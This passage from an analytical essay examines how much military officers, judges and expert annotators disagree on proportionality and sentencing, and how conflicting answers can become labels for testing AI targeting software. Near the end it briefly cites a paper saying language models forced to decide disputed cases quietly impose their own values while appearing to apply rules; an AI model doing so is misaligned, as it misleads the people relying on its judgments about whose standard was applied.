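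A real commander usually has a staff, a legal adviser and the chance to ask for more information, while the respondents had only a few sentences and their own opinion. A legal adviser who sees many strikes might make different commanders' decisions more consistent. Or the adviser might add to the inconsistency, because the outcome would also depend on how strict the lawyer on duty is.

A better experiment would give each officer descriptions of about ten strikes, including the expected deaths, and repeat three of them a few weeks later. Some officers would answer alone and others after talking to a legal adviser, which would show whether advice makes their answers vary less.

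### Training and the politics of future officers

An army that wanted its officers to judge more alike would probably start by training them in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war. *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* (2024), an article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports surveys of officer cadets and US Army veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan. Even light training had some effect on attitudes to civilians. Intensive training clearly moved attitudes towards restraint, perhaps far enough for some people to put the protection of civilians ahead of their own side's safety.

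Officers can become more restrained without agreeing more, though. Suppose three officers have limits of 2, 8 and 32 deaths for some strike, and training halves these to 1, 4 and 16. Each limit is still four times the next lowest, so the noise, counted in doublings, is unchanged.

*The moral foundations of restraint* (Bell, Gift and Monten, 2022) reports a survey of cadets in 12 US Army officer training battalions about conflicts between protecting civilians, gaining a military advantage and keeping their own soldiers safe. Democratic-leaning cadets generally gave more priority to civilians than Republican-leaning cadets did. Part of this gap remained among cadets who had been through sustained training, including in the law of war. The survey measured general priorities rather than judgments of particular strikes, so its results can't be converted into a number of deaths. But they make it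 less likely that the political gap among Israeli lawyers is specific to Israel or to civilian respondents.

### What expert workshops record

Experts can seem much more united when they discuss cases together. Schmitt (2024), in *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka*, describes a workshop at the US Naval War College that revived a method, dating from 1901, of analysing the law through invented situations. Academics took part alongside military lawyers from the United States, Israel, the Netherlands and Britain who had long experience of advising on targets. Laurie Blank and Eric Jensen, two of the critics of public surveys, were among the participants. The group worked through eight situations in a war between two fictional countries, including one on precautions and proportionality.

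Schmitt says that one or more participants sometimes disagreed with the broader consensus. But the published analysis reflects his own sense, as project director, of the group's general approach, and he notes that even he did not necessarily agree with every conclusion. This works for teaching, since students want to see how an experienced lawyer would reason through a case. It is much less useful for measuring noise, because a reported consensus can mean that all 15 people agreed, or that eight agreed and seven stopped objecting.

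The report of the Quebec meeting recorded more of the disagreement, but usually in words such as "most" and "several", which are too vague to calculate a spread from.

The workshop does not contradict the 2020 experiment. Its organizers chose the participants carefully, let them talk and wrote up what they broadly agreed on, while De Wijze and colleagues measured how far apart people's judgments were. A workshop could do both by having everyone write down a limit before and after the discussion. If the limits moved closer together, the organizers would still need to find out whether people had learned from each other or deferred to the most senior person in the room.

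### What to do about the disagreement

Three of the researchers behind the 2020 experiment, de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, argue in *In Bello Proportionality* (2022) that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance. They propose approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from a person's character instead of from rules or consequences. The question becomes roughly whether the commander decided as a decent and conscientious person would.

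We can identify some bad decisions this way without an agreed number. A commander who never asks who lives next door to the target has done something wrong, however few people die. But two conscientious commanders may have very different limits, and good character doesn't determine which limit they should use.

Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, would focus on the procedures the army follows before it decides to attack and when it investigates harm to civilians afterwards. One of his reasons is psychological. In an article quoted in Quist's *The Problem with Proportionality in War*, he and the psychologist Paul Slovic warn that "an overreliance on gut instinct and emotion" can cut deliberation short.

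An advantage of Cohen's proposal is that outsiders can check whether it was followed. An investigator can establish, for example, that nobody estimated the casualties before the strike in Mosul. Good procedure should also reduce the differences between people's forecasts, though it will probably do less to reduce differences in how they weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

Investigators must judge a decision without hindsight, but they already know how many people died, and people tend to think worse of a decision that turned out badly. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Broude and Levy (2019) examine whether it can affect judgments about proportionality in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*. An army could guard against it by having some reviewers assess the decision before they learn the death toll.

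Defenders of the rule worry less about disagreement because they think the law deliberately leaves commanders some discretion. JCFA, a policy institute in Jerusalem, wants reviewers to respect a field commander's professional judgment within limits, and it points to what Western armies do. In April 2004, US forces called off their first attempt to retake the Iraqi city of Fallujah after a few days because so many civilians had been killed or hurt. They attacked again that November with enormous firepower, and reports of the number killed range from a few hundred to several thousand. Such examples show what armies have been willing to accept, but an army can be wrong about what the law allows.

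Defenders also complain that critics judge attacks by their results. JINSA's *Disproportionate Confusion About Proportionality* argues that a death toll is inconclusive until one knows what military advantage the attacker expected. Geoffrey Corn's *The conduct of hostilities, attack effects and criminal accountability* (2024) similarly treats results as relevant evidence that is rarely beyond dispute. They are right about how to judge real attacks, but this doesn't explain the disagreement among the Israeli lawyers, who judged a plan before anyone had carried it out.

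The argument from discretion is stronger. If the law allows any limit between 5 and 20 deaths for a certain target, De Wijze and colleagues may have been asking for more convergence than the law requires. But then a commander may lawfully accept 20 deaths, so the law protects civilians only beyond that number. How much protection this gives depends on the width of the range, and people who defend discretion rarely give numbers.

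An experiment could test their position by asking officers about the same target with 1, 5, 20, 100 and 500 expected deaths. If nearly everyone accepted 1 and refused 100, the rule would have firm outer limits, and the disagreement in between could be the discretion its defenders describe. If a quarter of the officers still accepted 500, it would be hard to argue that officers shared a sense of the limit.

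## What courts show about variation between judges

Armed forces rarely publish their targeting decisions, so outsiders can't compare one commander with the next. Courts keep better records. Thousands of trained judges apply loose standards to similar cases, and nothing that happens later will show whether a robber should have got six years in prison or nine. Clerks often assign cases at random, and groups of judges have sometimes agreed to decide the same case separately.

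### Fifty judges and the same files

In the spring of 1974, the federal trial judges of New York, Connecticut and Vermont sentenced the same offenders on paper. Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, describe how 50 judges received 30 files over six weeks. Each file was a presentence report, in which a probation officer sets out the crime and the offender's background. The first 20 came from real cases chosen to be broadly typical of the judges' work. These are the sentences in four of them:

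| Crime | Most severe | Median | Least severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion or racketeering | 20 years in prison, $65,000 fine | 10 years in prison, $50,000 fine | 3 years in prison |
| Bank robbery | 18 years in prison, $5,000 fine | 10 years in prison | 5 years in prison |
| Theft from interstate commerce | 7½ years in prison | 3 years in prison | 4 years' probation |
| Possession of narcotics | 2 years in prison | 1 year in prison | 1 year's probation |

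The disagreement extended beyond a few eccentric judges. In the extortion case, 12 of the 45 judges whose sentences could be ranked gave at least 15 years, and another 12 gave 8 years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison. Even without the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case, they still disagreed about prison in 12 cases.

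Level noise arises when some judges are harsher overall than others. Partridge and Eldridge found very few judges who were consistently harsh or lenient. Almost every judge was relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others, so most of the variation was pattern noise. Some of it may have been occasion noise, which can't be ruled out because no judge sentenced the same offender twice. Judges with many years on the bench also disagreed widely, so experience didn't help much.

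Judges may take less care when no real person goes to prison, so the experiment could exaggerate their disagreement. Partridge and Eldridge thought this effect was probably weak, because experienced judges varied about as much on crimes they saw all the time. The experiment could also understate variation, because the judges read identical files. In real cases, two probation officers may describe similar offenders differently, much as two analysts may give a commander different casualty estimates for the same strike.

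### The luck of the draw in asylum cases

If a clerk assigns asylum cases at random, all the judges in one building should see roughly the same mix of applicants over time, so a large gap between their grant rates must come mostly from the judges. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 US immigration judges over four and a half years. In Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5 percent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another.

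If those two judges had received identical cases, they would have disagreed about at least 83 percent of them, because the second would have granted at least that many claims that the first refused. But similar grant rates would not have shown that they agreed, since two judges who each grant half of all claims could agree on every case or on none. Comparing grant rates reveals level noise but can miss pattern noise entirely, so this kind of comparison would have found much less disagreement among the sentencing judges of 1974 than giving them identical files did.

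Asylum decisions also mix prediction with judgment more than the sentencing exercise did. An immigration judge has to decide whether the applicant is telling the truth and what might happen to them at home. A judge who grants few claims may demand stronger evidence of danger or believe fewer people. Commanders' approval rates for strikes would mix forecasts and values in the same way.

The gaps between judges persist. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a research group that collects US court records, gives individual judges' asylum grant rates over the six years to August 2025. They ranged from 4.8 to 97.1 percent in San Francisco and from 2.6 to 92.4 percent in New York. These ranges compare the most extreme judges in each court, and some of the difference may come from their caseloads. For example, some judges hear more cases of people who are in detention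 or have no lawyer. Judges who served in different years also worked under different policies.

The whole system has since become much stricter. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), judges denied 94.1 percent of claims in June 2026 and granted asylum in 5.5 percent. The government had replaced much of the bench, with 279 judges fired or resigning over two fiscal years. But of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three quarters also denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021.

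Judges who refuse nearly every claim will also agree with one another more often, whether or not they are right. If two judges each grant 5.5 percent of the same claims, they can disagree on at most 11 percent of them. A measurement of these judges from 2021 would have been an outdated human baseline for software in 2026, because the court's decisions had changed so much. A new government or a new war could change officers' judgments just as quickly.

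### Numbers that should not matter

A third method is to change a legally irrelevant detail and see whether the decision changes. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie used invented cases to do this with more than 600 trial judges in three countries in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (2015). They looked for anchoring, the tendency of people's judgments to shift toward a number they have just seen, and for related effects.

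Judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years. They awarded more compensation when they knew the law capped awards, and their awards changed when a plaintiff mentioned a sum seen on a television court show. The order of the cases also affected their sentences.

Rachlinski and colleagues conclude from this that judges construct the number on the spot, rather than starting with a fixed idea of the right sentence and sometimes reporting it inaccurately. They compare judges to shoppers, who know that a large house is worth more than an iPad, but would pay a price for either that depends partly on their mood and on what they have just been looking at.

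If they are right, an officer may have no fixed limit on civilian deaths until somebody asks him for one. His ranking of strikes would then be more trustworthy than his numbers. The finding about caps is also a problem for armies that use casualty cut-offs, because a commander who knows that strikes with up to 30 expected deaths need no higher approval may come to see 15 as moderate. Nobody tested that on the judges, but an army could test it by giving officers the same strike with different cut-offs.

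### A general before the appeals court

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports the judicial experiment closest to the law of war. In it, 32 US federal judges decided a war crimes appeal from the ICTY, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They had briefs from both sides and nearly an hour to decide, and most of them did not know this field of law. But they ruled on criminal responsibility for helping an armed group and did not weigh civilian deaths against military advantage.

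The defendant was the top general of a country next to Bosnia. He had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an armed group there, knowing that it was committing atrocities against civilians. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes. Both sides agreed on the facts. His help was not "specifically directed" at the crimes, and the only question was whether the law required it to be.

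The researchers randomly varied which general the judges read about and whether an earlier decision by the same appeals court supported or rejected that requirement. Some judges read about a Croat who regretted the bloodshed, and others about a Serb who had told the court he regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Neither man's attitude had any bearing on his guilt. Law professors surveyed for the study expected the earlier decision to matter more than the choice of general.

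The precedent had no detectable effect. In the decisions listed in the researchers' *Online Appendix* (2026), 9 of the 14 judges who saw the precedent favouring the general upheld his conviction (64 percent), as did 11 of the 18 who saw the precedent against him (61 percent). But 13 of 15 judges upheld the conviction when the general was a Serb, and only 7 of 17 did when he was a Croat, a gap of about 45 percentage points.

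Three judges seem to have pressed the wrong button, since their written reasons support convicting the general but the computer recorded a reversal. With those entries corrected, 14 of 15 judges upheld the Serb's conviction and 9 of 17 upheld the Croat's, which still leaves a gap of 40 points. With so few judges the gap is very uncertain, and a rough calculation from the original figures suggests it could be between 15 and 75 points. The two versions also differed in more than the general's likeability, because the Serb's case involved the siege of Sarajevo and the Croat's involved Mostar, and some judges may have brought their own memories of the war to the case.

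In their written reasons, the judges discussed the statute, the precedent and the dangers of a broad or narrow rule. Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges did not mention the defendant's characteristics. One judge did refer to the Croat's remorse, but only to dismiss it. Officers' explanations may likewise not reveal why they disagree, because an officer could honestly write about military advantage while being influenced by something else in the file.

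The 45-point gap looks exceptional beside later experiments. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, gave the appeal to judges in six more countries and pooled the results with the Americans', for 299 judges in all. The gap between the two defendants was 9 points, which could be due to chance. If the gap among the 29 Americans in that sample was still about 45 points, they alone accounted for nearly half of the 9 points. The precedents made a difference of only 5 or 6 points, even though judges outside the United States could also receive one based on exactly the same facts.

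The judges in this larger study then chose a prison sentence. The instructions included an example sentence of 10, 25 or 40 years, and judges who saw a longer example tended to give a longer sentence. The link was weak (a rank correlation of 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match) but unlikely to be due to chance.

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges a car accident case and found no sign that sympathy for a party affected the outcome, and only weak evidence that the law did. A hateful general may provoke stronger feelings than a motorist. Targeting decisions seem closer to the general's case, because officers often know who the enemy is and may hate him.

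Researchers who can't recruit judges often use law students, which is risky. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared 31 of the federal judges with 91 students at elite law schools. The students followed the precedent and were not swayed by the defendant, while the judges did the reverse. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, found that a language model behaved like the students. Half of the Israeli lawyers who judged the plan to kill two militants were still studying, though they already had law degrees. Cadets may be just as poor a substitute for commanders.

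The tribunal's own judges split on the same legal question. In December 2015 its appeals chamber decided by three votes to two that help need not be specifically directed at a crime, and ordered a retrial of the former head and deputy head of the Serbian secret police. Opinio Juris' *The Arbitrariness of ICTY Jurisprudence (Specific-Direction Style)* (2015) said the result could be predicted from the names of the judges on the panel. The judges were specialists with a full record and months to think, so the disagreement in the experiment was not just due to haste or unfamiliar law.

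### Guidelines, councils and appeals

The United States adopted sentencing guidelines in the 1980s to try to make federal sentences more consistent. A judge uses a table to find the sentencing range, in months, for the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record. At first, judges had to stay within the range unless they could justify a departure.

Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback compared judges with similar caseloads and found that the sentencing guidelines significantly reduced the differences between them. Two of the three researchers worked for the US Sentencing Commission, which is responsible for the guidelines, so they were not fully independent. They measured how severe each judge was on average, which captures level noise. They called these differences in averages the tip of the iceberg, because judges disagree much more when they sentence identical offenders. The guidelines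 may well have reduced pattern noise too, since they tie the sentence to particular facts, but averages can't show whether they did.

In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. Judges still have to consult them but are freer to depart from them. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compares the median prison sentences of 873 judges who sentenced 301,326 people between 2016 and 2020. Judges differed widely in some courthouses and largely agreed in others, according to TRAC's *The Impact of the Identity of the Judge on Sentencing* (2021). The amount of disagreement can therefore vary greatly between groups of people working under the same advisory rules. These sentences can't show how much variation the 2005 change added, because they were all imposed after it.

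The main objection to strict guidelines is that they can lead judges to treat different cases alike. Suppose two people commit the same crime, but one deserves two years in prison and the other six. (Nobody can know this in practice.) Suppose also that judges with full discretion get both sentences right on average but typically miss by one year, so their mean squared error is 1. A rule that gives everyone four years has no noise, but it is wrong by two years each time, so its mean squared error is 4.

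An army could do the same thing by allowing at most ten civilian deaths per target. Its officers would agree, but they would accept as many deaths to destroy a parked truck as a headquarters. A better guideline would set different limits for different kinds of target, but someone would still have to choose the limits, and officers could still disagree about which kind of target they were looking at.

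Ramji-Nogales and colleagues did not want quotas for asylum judges either. They recommended better training and more independent appeals. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law professor who wrote a reply to them, also warned against drastic remedies. Some inconsistency may be reasonable to accept if removing it would stop judges from deciding independently, but it is harder to accept when one judge grants 5 percent of claims and another in the same building grants 88 percent.

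Talking to colleagues is a milder remedy. In one of the New York districts in the 1974 study, judges had for years discussed each case with two colleagues before sentencing. When they judged the study's written cases alone, they still disagreed widely. Years of consultation had evidently not taught them a common approach, though the discussions may have brought individual sentences closer together. Similarly, a legal adviser might make a commander's decisions more consistent only while the adviser is present.

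Appeals can correct bad decisions, but they also add some variation. In the US cases that Cohen and Dehejia (2024) examined in *Judges Judging Judges*, appeals courts reversed trial judges 39 percent of the time. Since 2000, a trial judge nominated by a Republican president has been about 9 percentage points more likely to be reversed by a panel of three Democratic nominees than by a panel of three Republican nominees. An army that sends hard cases to a higher headquarters should therefore check how consistent the headquarters is.

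### From the courtroom to the duty roster

An army could copy all three designs. The simplest is to give officers identical files, and testing the effect of an irrelevant detail takes only a second version of the file. The asylum method might work too, because the officer who receives a strike request is often whoever is on duty. If the kinds of requests that arrive are largely unrelated to who is on duty, officers' approval rates can be compared as those of judges in one courthouse are.

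Comparing officers by their approval rates would take many requests. An officer who approves half of all strikes in the long run could approve 30 to 70 percent of 25 requests by chance. With 400 requests, the range narrows to 45 to 55 percent. Approval rates may also differ because officers receive different requests. Night shifts may bring different targets from day shifts, and staff may hold a doubtful request until an officer they know to be lenient comes on duty.

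How much judges disagree in court is a poor guide to how much commanders disagree about strikes. A sentencing judge knows what the offender did, while a commander has to predict what a bomb will do. Courts hear both sides, but nobody in a targeting cell speaks for the people near the target unless a legal adviser takes on that role. A prisoner can be released after a successful appeal, but review of a strike can save lives only if it happens before the strike. These differences are reasons to expect more noise among commanders. On the other hand, officers in one command share orders, training and a superior who can tell them to be stricter, which could make them more consistent than judges, who guard their independence.

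Time may matter most. Several American judges in the war crimes experiment complained that 50 minutes was too short. One wrote that the outcome "could have been completely different" with the usual time for review, and another gave no judgment. A commander whose troops are under fire may have only a few minutes. Researchers could measure the effect of time pressure by randomly assigning officers either five minutes or an hour to review the same strike files, then comparing how much answers vary within each group.

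## Turning conflicting answers into labels

An army that gives ten officers the same strike file may get conflicting answers, but most tests of software need one label per case. The evaluator therefore has to merge the answers or score the machine against all of them. This choice can determine which of two machines scores better.

### Sorting the disagreements

Suppose ten experts judge an early draft of the radio case, in which a strike would kill about 12 civilians and let an army cross a river six days sooner. They split five to five, and each writes a sentence explaining the answer. The five who called the strike excessive give very different explanations. One thought that ambulances also relied on the radio. Another wanted to know whether the army could cross somewhere else. A third had pressed the wrong button. The other two understood the case and thought 12 deaths were too many for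 six days.

| Why people disagree | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| They read the case differently | Their explanations describe different facts | Rewrite the unclear sentence |
| They lack information | They are unsure, or name a missing fact | Add the fact |
| Someone slipped | The explanation doesn't fit the answer, or the person later withdraws it | Ask again, or have someone check the answer against the case |
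| They hold different values | They accept the same facts and give the same answers again later | Keep every answer |

The researcher adds that only soldiers use the radio and that there is no other crossing, then gives the new version to all ten experts. The one who worried about ambulances and the one who pressed the wrong button now call the strike proportionate. The one who asked about other crossings still objects, so the split is seven to three. Asking all ten again matters because people who approved the strike may also have misread the description or pressed the wrong button. If the researcher had questioned only the objectors, every correction would have favoured approval.

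*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) calls a task ambiguous if it gives too little information to settle what it means, and vague if it doesn't make clear where to draw the line. The draft was ambiguous about who used the radio, and adding a sentence fixed that. But "excessive" is vague, so rewriting the draft to include more facts about the radio won't show where it begins.

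Slips are common even among trained people. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave four annotators 500 pairs of sentences and asked them to explain whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. At least a month later, the annotators judged whether each explanation made sense, including their own, without being told who had written it. In one pair, the first sentence put a price at as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second put it at up to $5. One annotator had answered that the second followed from the first, but all four later rejected that answer, including the person who gave it.

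The annotators no longer accepted about 11 percent of their own explanations. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement, was 0.35 at first and rose to 0.50 once the researchers removed answers that the annotators who gave them no longer accepted. It reached 0.69 when they kept only answers that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. The rise to 0.50 is better evidence that the procedure removes mistakes than the rise to 0.69, because deleting answers that colleagues reject is bound to increase agreement. Permissive colleagues might reject a strict officer's answers even if he had made no mistake. Some disagreement remained after both checks, with an average of 1.28 different answers per pair.

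Researchers can also sort cases by measuring how unsure each person is separately from how much people disagree. Chen and Zhang (2023) did this in *Judgment Sieve* with ratings of how toxic online comments were. They added context where individuals were unsure. Where people disagreed, they had a group discuss the comment and write new guidelines. Context reduced uncertainty by 25.7 percent in the most ambiguous tenth of comments, and the guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2 percent in the most disputed tenth. However, adding context to every comment increased disagreement by 3.5 percent.

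Guidelines are a risky way to reduce disagreements about values, because they may do so by telling people what to answer. If a committee wrote that 12 deaths are acceptable for a six-day advantage, the experts would probably agree much more often, but the label would reflect the committee's view instead of the experts'.

Adjudication has a similar limit. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, a 2026 study of how well AI answers questions about patients with a blood cancer, used two annotators for each question and had a senior haematologist decide when they disagreed. The haematologist also sorted the disagreements into errors that would not have changed a clinical decision, those that would have led to different care, and cases where both answers were right but one gave more detail. The haematologist could check the patient's record. Someone who adjudicates how many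 deaths are too many has no record to check, so the final label is an eleventh person's opinion in place of the other ten.

### Majority vote and the Dawid–Skene model

The simplest way to get one label is to take the most common answer. This works well if there is a right answer, each person is more likely than not to find it, and people make mistakes independently. For example, if 11 analysts study a photograph to decide whether a building is a block of flats, and each has a 70 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 92 percent of the time.

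This calculation doesn't apply to weighing deaths against military advantage. If 70 percent of officers approve a strike, that doesn't mean each officer has a 70 percent chance of being right. Majority vote also discards the size of the majority, so a vote of 6 to 5 produces the same label as a vote of 11 to 0.

The Dawid–Skene model, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, also estimates how reliable each person is. In its usual form the calculation runs in a loop:

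1. Take the majority answer as a first guess at the truth in each case.
2. Compare each person's answers with those guesses to estimate how often that person makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer in each case, so that reliable people count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This method can recover the right answer when several careless people outvote two careful ones. But it assumes that every case has one true answer, that each person's error rates stay the same from case to case, and that, for a given true answer, people's errors are unrelated to one another.

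Suppose ten officers judge 100 strikes. All ten approve 40 of them and all ten refuse another 20. On the remaining 40, the same three officers always refuse and the other seven approve. The three refuse because they accept fewer civilian deaths than their colleagues do, not because they are careless, and they would give the same answers next month.

By majority vote, 80 strikes are proportionate and 20 are excessive. Against those labels, the seven permissive officers are always right, while the three strict ones wrongly refuse 40 of the 80 proportionate strikes, an error rate of 50 percent. Since the seven have apparently never approved an excessive strike, the model assigns a probability of 100 percent to "proportionate" in all 40 disputed cases, even though the officers split seven to three. It also counts the minority's principled disagreement as inaccuracy.

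If the panel had seven strict officers and three permissive ones, the 40 disputed strikes would all count as excessive, and the permissive officers would appear to miss 40 of 60 excessive strikes. The result would reverse because the group sizes changed, even though both groups judged every strike as before.

A researcher can often detect this problem in the data. If the three strict officers refused half of the 80 strikes at random, all three would refuse the same strike only about ten times. They do so 40 times, so their answers follow a shared pattern. Repeating the cases would also help tell careless people from strict ones. The Dawid–Skene model is still useful for questions such as what kind of building a photograph shows, where a person who disagrees with the truth has made a mistake.

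### Soft labels and a reversed ranking

A soft label keeps the share of people who gave each answer. For the radio case, the label would be 70 percent "proportionate" and 30 percent "excessive". Scoring machines against soft labels can change which one does better, even on a single case.

Suppose machine A gives "proportionate" a probability of 95 percent and machine B gives it 70 percent. A common way to score such answers is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the machine gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and confident mistakes cost a lot. With a soft label, the researcher calculates the loss for each possible answer and weights it by the share of experts who chose that answer:

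Loss for A = −0.7 × ln(0.95) − 0.3 × ln(0.05) = 0.93

Loss for B = −0.7 × ln(0.70) − 0.3 × ln(0.30) = 0.61

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to "proportionate" | 95% | 70% |
| Log loss against the majority label | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Log loss against the soft label | 0.93 | 0.61 |

Machine A wins easily when scored against the majority label and loses clearly when scored against the soft label. Its 95 percent could be a good estimate of the probability that most experts will approve the strike, but it is a poor estimate of the share who will. The researcher should therefore decide which of these the machine has to predict, and tell its developers before the test.

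Machine B predicted the split exactly, but its loss is still 0.61, the lowest possible on a seven-to-three case. A perfect prediction on a unanimous case has a loss of zero. A machine's average loss can therefore be higher on a second set of strikes because people disagreed more about them, even if its predictions were no worse.

Partly for such reasons, the organizers of a recurring competition on predicting human disagreement have stopped using this measure, which they call cross-entropy. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that it behaves counterintuitively. For answers in categories, the organizers instead add up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. By that measure A scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, while B still wins, and its perfect prediction now scores zero.

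But ten experts are too few to set the soft label precisely. If seven of ten approve, the share of all such experts who would approve could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. Machine A would have the lower log loss if the true share were above about 85 percent, so a larger panel could reverse the ranking again. This is a serious weakness for a single strike, but over several hundred strikes the sampling errors would partly cancel out and the comparison would be much more reliable.

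Soft labels are most informative when the same strike appears with several expected death tolls. In the earlier example, ten people had limits ranging from 0 to 50 deaths. Seven of them would approve the strike with five expected deaths, but only two would approve it with 20. A machine that predicts human judgments well should reproduce this decline in approval as well as the split at each death toll.

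A soft label reflects mistakes as well as differences in values. If one of the three people who objected to the radio strike had pressed the wrong button, the label would be 70 percent when it should be 80. Researchers therefore need to separate mistakes from differences in values before they calculate the label.

### When both answers are reasonable

A yes-or-no question forces people to choose even if they think a conscientious commander could lawfully go either way. Suppose ten experts judge two strikes, and the researcher also asks which answers they consider reasonable:

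| | Only "proportionate" is reasonable | Only "excessive" is reasonable | Both are reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Strike 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

If the six undecided experts on strike 2 have to choose and split evenly, both strikes get seven votes for "proportionate" and three for "excessive", so their soft labels are identical. But three experts think approving strike 1 would be wrong, and none think that about strike 2. This difference matters a great deal if the law allows commanders a range of answers, as most of the experts in Quebec believed. A machine that refused strike 2 would contradict seven of the ten votes, although six of the experts would find its answer reasonable.

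Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this condition rating indeterminacy. They tested nine commercial language models on 11 tasks in which the models rated the output of other AI systems in place of people. Researchers normally choose a model for this work by checking how often it agrees with people who had to pick one answer. Guerdan and colleagues also used "response sets", where raters select every answer that seems reasonable. The usual approach picked models that performed up to 31 percent worse than those chosen with response sets.

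The problem arises because people and machines may break ties differently. For example, officers and a machine might both rate either answer to strike 2 as reasonable, but when forced to choose, the officers usually pick "excessive" and the machine usually picks "proportionate". They would seem to disagree even though they rate the answers the same way. Another machine could match the officers' forced answers but differ considerably from them on which answers it rates as reasonable.

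No calculation can fully repair this afterwards. In an earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers don't determine the response sets behind them, even if nobody makes mistakes. The simplest remedy is to offer a third option, such as "either answer is reasonable". In their simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of model more than any other change they tried, which suggests spending money on more raters.

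For strikes, it would be best to ask both questions. An officer's own verdict shows what he would decide, and his response set shows which decisions he would tolerate from a colleague. Some officers will probably tick both answers to avoid a hard choice, so the researcher should check how often they tick both on easy cases.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that when a language model is forced to decide disputed cases, it brings in its own values while the result looks like a plain application of the rules. The paper calls this "normative smuggling". If a model's labels for these cases were used to score another machine, the test would partly measure how similar the two machines' values were.

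### Who is on the panel

Soft labels depend on whom the researcher recruits. Among the Israeli lawyers who judged the plan to kill two militants, 90.9 percent of hawks and 52.1 percent of doves found it proportionate. These rates give very different results for two panels that differ only in their politics:

80 percent hawks: 0.8 × 90.9 + 0.2 × 52.1 = 83 percent approval

20 percent hawks: 0.2 × 90.9 + 0.8 × 52.1 = 60 percent approval

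A machine that predicted 83 percent would match the first panel's label exactly and miss the second's by 23 points. The majority label is "proportionate" for both panels, so it doesn't show this difference. With a more dangerous plan, the majority labels might differ too. If 75 percent of hawks and 30 percent of doves approved, the plan would get 66 percent of the vote on the panel with more hawks and be rejected with 39 percent on the panel with more doves.

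Researchers could at least make the composition of the panel explicit. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that predicts how each person in a dataset would rate a new online comment. The user decides who should sit on a jury, for example six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws people who fit that description, predicts their ratings and combines the ratings into a verdict. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, 14 percent of the classifications changed.

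The system can also look for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. For the more dangerous plan, the expected approval from a jury of twelve would be 52.5 percent of the vote with six hawks and 48.8 percent with five, so replacing one juror could change the label. Showing this to a commander would reveal how easily the verdict could change, which the label "proportionate" alone would not.

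These juries consist of predictions, however, and individual answers are hard to predict. The three systems that did best on soft labels in Leonardelli and colleagues' tests all predicted each rater's answer and added up the results, which suggests the approach has promise. But on a dataset where 506 people judged whether replies on social media were ironic, the best system got 28.9 percent of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6 percent for always guessing the most common answer.

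The competition's winning system gained a lot from examples of each rater's earlier answers and almost nothing from details such as age and gender, although these details did help some smaller models. An army that wants to predict its colonels' judgments should therefore collect several from each colonel and be wary of inferring their answers from rank or nationality. All the raters in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict a new person's answers.

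An army's legal office could openly choose a jury that approves the strikes its commanders already want to carry out, so openness alone doesn't make a jury the right one. The right mix of people depends on what standard the machine should meet, but researchers should always publish the mix they used. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from language-technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers mentioned how annotators were recruited for about 90 percent of the tasks, but described training for only 19 percent and made the guidelines available for 34 percent. For subjective questions, Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting annotators' relevant background, such as age and political orientation.

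### Weighting experts by past accuracy

Researchers can ask experts to forecast the civilian harm from past strikes, compare the forecasts with the known results, and give more weight to the experts whose forecasts were most accurate. This weighting doesn't depend on how many experts share a view.

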